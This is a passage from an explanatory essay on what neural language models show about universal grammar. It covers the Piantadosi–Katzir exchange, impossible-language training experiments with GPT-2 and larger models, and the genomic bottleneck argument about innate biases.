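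It would be much harder to show that universal grammar does not exist. A network that mastered questions might still fail on island constraints or "wanna" contraction, and nativists are right if children have even one piece of innate, language-specific knowledge. If general learners matched children on every construction, universal grammar would be unnecessary as an explanation, but children could still have it, because an animal can be born with an ability that it could also have learned.

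A network's failure is also limited evidence. It shows that one design, trained in one way on one collection of text, did not learn the rule. Children might succeed because they have a different general bias, or because they hear intonation and can often guess what a speaker means. Thomas McCoy's networks, for example, failed to learn the question rule from one set of data. Futrell and Mahowald report that Ahuja and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective and got networks that learned the rule from the same data, so the earlier failure depended on what the networks were trained to do.

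Failures would be stronger evidence if many different networks failed on the same construction and all succeeded once they had a bias towards phrases. Children would then probably need something like that bias too, although they might have learned it earlier or use it outside language.

### Piantadosi and Katzir

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi draws a much bolder conclusion in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), which he first circulated in 2023. He regards language models as theories of language, because fitting parameters can be a way of choosing between theories. Suppose that a physicist doesn't know whether a force weakens with distance r or with its square. The physicist can write

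F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

and find the value of α that best fits the measurements. A value near 0 favours the square, and a value near 1 favours plain distance. Piantadosi thinks that training a network does the same thing over an enormous range of possible theories, although it is much harder to tell which theory the final weights express.

Large language models write grammatical stories, though nobody gave them the principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. When Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to make a question from "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain", it moved the correct "is". He writes that these models "essentially lay this issue to rest", meaning the poverty of the stimulus.

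But Piantadosi also estimates that the models had at least a few thousand times as much text as a child, and says it will be important to test them with less. This is a bigger concession than he seems to think, because Chomsky's argument is about what children can learn from the speech they hear. ChatGPT's training text probably also included linguists' discussions of such questions. Piantadosi predicted that, after small changes in design, networks would manage with as much text as a child gets, because most of the text teaches them about meaning and the world, not syntax. So far, results from small networks have supported his prediction better for everyday grammar than for the constructions linguists argue about.

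Other critics accused Piantadosi of a logical error. Swimming makes people wet, but a wet person may have been out in the rain. Similarly, a network that behaves like a speaker may work differently inside. Piantadosi replied that scientists routinely take a theory's successful predictions as evidence for it. He is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on what rival theories predict. Chomsky's theory also predicts that English speakers will ask "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?", so this observation favours neither theory.

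Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi in 2023 with cases where people and networks differ. English speakers accept "The man that Ann met and that Bob praised arrived" but not "The man that Ann met and that Bob praised the book arrived". When asked to choose between two such sentences, ChatGPT chose the ungrammatical one. Katzir argued that children learn the difference from far less text than ChatGPT was trained on, so they must have biases that the network lacks. He thought this argument would hold even if a later model got it right after more training.

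Katzir's reasoning is sound, but the missing bias need not be about language. Asking a chatbot about grammar is also a poor way to test its grammar because, as Futrell and Mahowald point out, it may answer such questions with a different system from the one it uses to produce ordinary text. Katzir's work with Lan and Chemla avoids this problem by measuring the probabilities that networks give to sentences.

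Katzir also pointed to patterns across languages. No known language has a word like "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" would mean that there are more boys than smokers. English can express this meaning with the verb "outnumber", but words like "every" and "most" never seem to work this way. Katzir sees no reason why a network would avoid such a word. Piantadosi answered that the pattern may follow from more general principles, and that studies of whether children find such words hard to learn have had mixed results.

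He also rejects the broad sense of universal grammar that Kodner and colleagues use, because a bias that learners need might not be innate, specific to language or of the form Chomsky proposed. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2025), the linguist Cristiano Chesi partly agrees with Piantadosi on the poverty of the stimulus, though he wants Chomsky's tradition to regain a central role in the study of language.

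### Impossible languages

Chomsky objects that networks can learn too much. In a 2023 newspaper article with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If universal grammar limits which languages children can learn, a network without that limit is a poor model of a child, even if it learns English well.

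Piantadosi finds it ironic that nativists once said learning was impossible without innate constraints and now complain that it works too well. But the two complaints are compatible, because a learner without the right bias might need extra data for real languages and still have no particular difficulty with languages that don't exist.

The article's only experimental evidence was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which recurrent networks learned which verbs go with which subjects even in partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim more thoroughly in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They created artificial languages by altering every sentence in the BabyLM corpus according to a rule, with a different rule for each language. Counting ordinary English, which they included for comparison, they had more than a dozen languages,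 and they trained a small GPT-2 from scratch five times on each. The table shows some of the rules applied to whole words in "The cat sleeps on the old red mat", although the researchers applied most of them to tokens.

| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for each sentence | old the mat on cat red the sleeps |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | cat the red sleeps mat old on the |
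| Even-odd shuffle | Every other word, then the rest | the sleeps the red cat on old mat |
| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed marker R runs backwards | the cat sleeps R mat red old the on |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence runs backwards | mat red old the on R sleeps cat the |
| Word hop | The verb's ending comes four words late | the cat sleep on the old red S mat |

They measured the network's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the network is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles, and ordinary English was always lower than any of the shuffled languages. The reversed languages came much closer to English, and the languages with moved endings differed from it very little. The network could learn to put the ending four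 words late, but it predicted endings better when they came straight after the verb.

Any reordering that can be undone leaves the text just as predictable for a perfect learner, because each English sentence corresponds to one reordered sentence with the same probability. A difference in perplexity between English and the reordered text is therefore evidence about the learner's biases. The random shuffle can't be undone and makes the text less predictable even for a perfect learner, so GPT-2's difficulty with it is no evidence of a bias towards human language.

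Kallini and colleagues think that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. The fixed shuffles move such words apart, while a full reversal keeps them close. This bias matches a real property of languages, but it concerns the distance between words, not how words group into phrases.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They argue that a fixed shuffle creates a different scrambled language for each sentence length, which would be harder to learn on any theory. Several other impossible languages were almost as easy to learn as English, which Bowers and Mitchell think rules out language models as models of people. Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, reply that every altered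 language was harder than English. Chomsky's claim of "equal facility" was too strong for this network, but some of the differences were so small that they can hardly explain why no community speaks such a language.

There is also little evidence about how hard people find impossible languages, and it would be unethical to raise a child on one to find out. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught volunteers real Italian and a version with impossible rules. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the volunteers learned both at a similar rate and to a similar accuracy. Nativists emphasise that the two versions engaged different brain regions, which may mean the volunteers treated the impossible rules as a puzzle.

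The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues never compared their impossible languages with ones based on phrases. In the ordinary version, the ending comes straight after the verb, a position you can also find by counting zero words from the verb. A better comparison would put the ending after the verb's whole object. The network would then need to identify a phrase, and the ending would often be just as far from the verb as in the impossible language.

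### Later tests

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with more languages and larger networks. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Reversing whole sentences made seven of the nine languages slightly easier or left them about as easy. Russian and Italian were harder for the network than every altered version of the other seven languages.

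This count gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and some of the changes were minor, such as swapping the first and third words. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently and used other training settings, which they admit could have affected the results. But they are right that a bias strong enough to explain why certain languages don't exist should not disappear when the settings change.

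Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table gives the percentage by which perplexity was higher for an altered language than for ordinary English.

| Altered language | GPT-2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84 | 92 | 39 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58 | 37 | 17 |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30 | 15 | 10 |
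| Partial reversal | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Word hop | 33 | 13 | 1 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master languages with impossible rules as long as the original meaning can be recovered, which is closer to Chomsky's prediction. They attribute this to the models' size, but a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a gap of only 2 per cent for word hop, much smaller than that of the Llama model six times its size. The larger models had also learned ordinary language from huge amounts of text before the researchers trained them on the altered sentences, so they may have learned to convert those sentences back into English, which a child learning a first language could not do.

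The type of network matters too. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2's prediction errors were about twice as large for two impossible languages as for a simple natural one, while recurrent networks' errors hardly differed. The paper tested only a few changes to English.

Linguists also disagree about which languages are impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) accepts that no known language has rules based on counting words, but says linguists have no solid theory of what human grammar rules out. It also calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of languages by degree of impossibility arbitrary. Without such a theory, neither side can say in advance which languages should be hard for a human-like network to learn.

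### Networks are biased too

Futrell and Mahowald think these experiments are more useful for finding out which biases help a learner than for accepting or rejecting networks as models of people. Their 2025 article, "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models", drew 25 commentaries, to which they replied in 2026. They credit linguistic theory with the best account of what speakers know, and do not think language models replace it. They think the models' success counts against the view that innate biases must be narrowly linguistic and must rule grammars out absolutely, but not against innate biases in general. A learner may instead have many weak preferences, some about language and some not.

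This is a reasonable position, though some linguists don't find it conciliatory. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz object that every learner has hard limits on what it can learn, and that a network's biases are specific to its design. Futrell and Mahowald answer that by this standard every learner would be domain-specific, so the term would no longer distinguish some learners from others.

Rawski and Heinz's point still matters because a network's design and training objective are biases too. Engineers have spent years selecting the designs that worked well, often by testing them on language. A nativist could therefore say that this selection gave the transformer some of the preparation that evolution gave children's brains. Finding that the transformer's biases are equally useful for learning things other than language would help show that they are general.

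### What fits in a genome

Any biases children are born with must come through their genes. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals can do many things too early to have learned them. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concludes that much of an animal's behaviour comes from brain wiring it is born with, even though its genome is far too small to specify each connection.

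The size of the gap is easy to estimate. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it can carry 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits or 750 megabytes in all. A brain has about 80 billion neurons, so picking out the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 36 bits. For 100 trillion connections, the full list would need

100 trillion × 36 bits = 3,600 trillion bits

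That is 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body. Even one bit per connection would take about 17,000 times its capacity.

So the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it acts as regularisation, because evolution can pass on only wiring that short rules can describe. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes an artificial version, in which researchers compress a network's weights into a much smaller "genome" and use it to set a new network's starting weights, so that the new network performs well without further training.

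This argument about wiring doesn't rule out universal grammar. The 700 bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for an adult's syntax would fit in 350 base pairs, so size alone is no obstacle, although genes don't store grammatical rules as text. Zador's examples also suggest that the innate part may be a framework for learning. Rats, for instance, are born with a tendency to map their surroundings but have to learn what is in each map.

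Chomsky said, in a remark Piantadosi quotes, that nobody could seriously propose that a child learns a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds. Piantadosi replies that the genome can't set every connection either, and that a single sentence can adjust millions of parameters at once.

### Evolution as earlier learning

If evolution is a kind of learning, as Hasson and colleagues suggest, a child's innate biases also come from data, collected over millions of years, so nature and experience no longer seem opposed.

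Evolutionary fitting may explain where the brain's biases originally came from, but Chomsky's argument is about what a child has before it hears any speech. A child inherits its ancestors' genes, not their experiences, so whatever those genes supply is innate, however evolution produced it. If evolution fitted human brains to language in particular, the result would be universal grammar, and Hasson and colleagues' account would be a version of nativism in which evolution does the fitting. If evolution fitted brains to seeing, moving and planning, and people later used the same abilities for language, the biases would be innate but not specific to language.

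Evolution has had little time to produce biases specific to language. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and 300,000 years is about 12,000 generations. If language is no older than that, evolution did most of its fitting on brains without language. This favours general biases, but it is also consistent with Chomsky's more recent view that the innate part specific to language is very small.

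The trillions of words used to train a language model can't be counted as a substitute for evolution as well as childhood, because the model trains on the language it has to learn, while evolution prepared children's brains without any English. What children inherit from evolution also has to fit into a genome of 750 megabytes. A network with 14 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 28 gigabytes, about 37 times as much.

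Studies of other animals can help show which biases are specific to language. Piantadosi cites experiments in which monkeys and crows handled sequences with nested structure. If their abilities are related to ours, nesting is probably not unique to language. But these experiments don't explain why English speakers reject "What will Selim sell his car and?"
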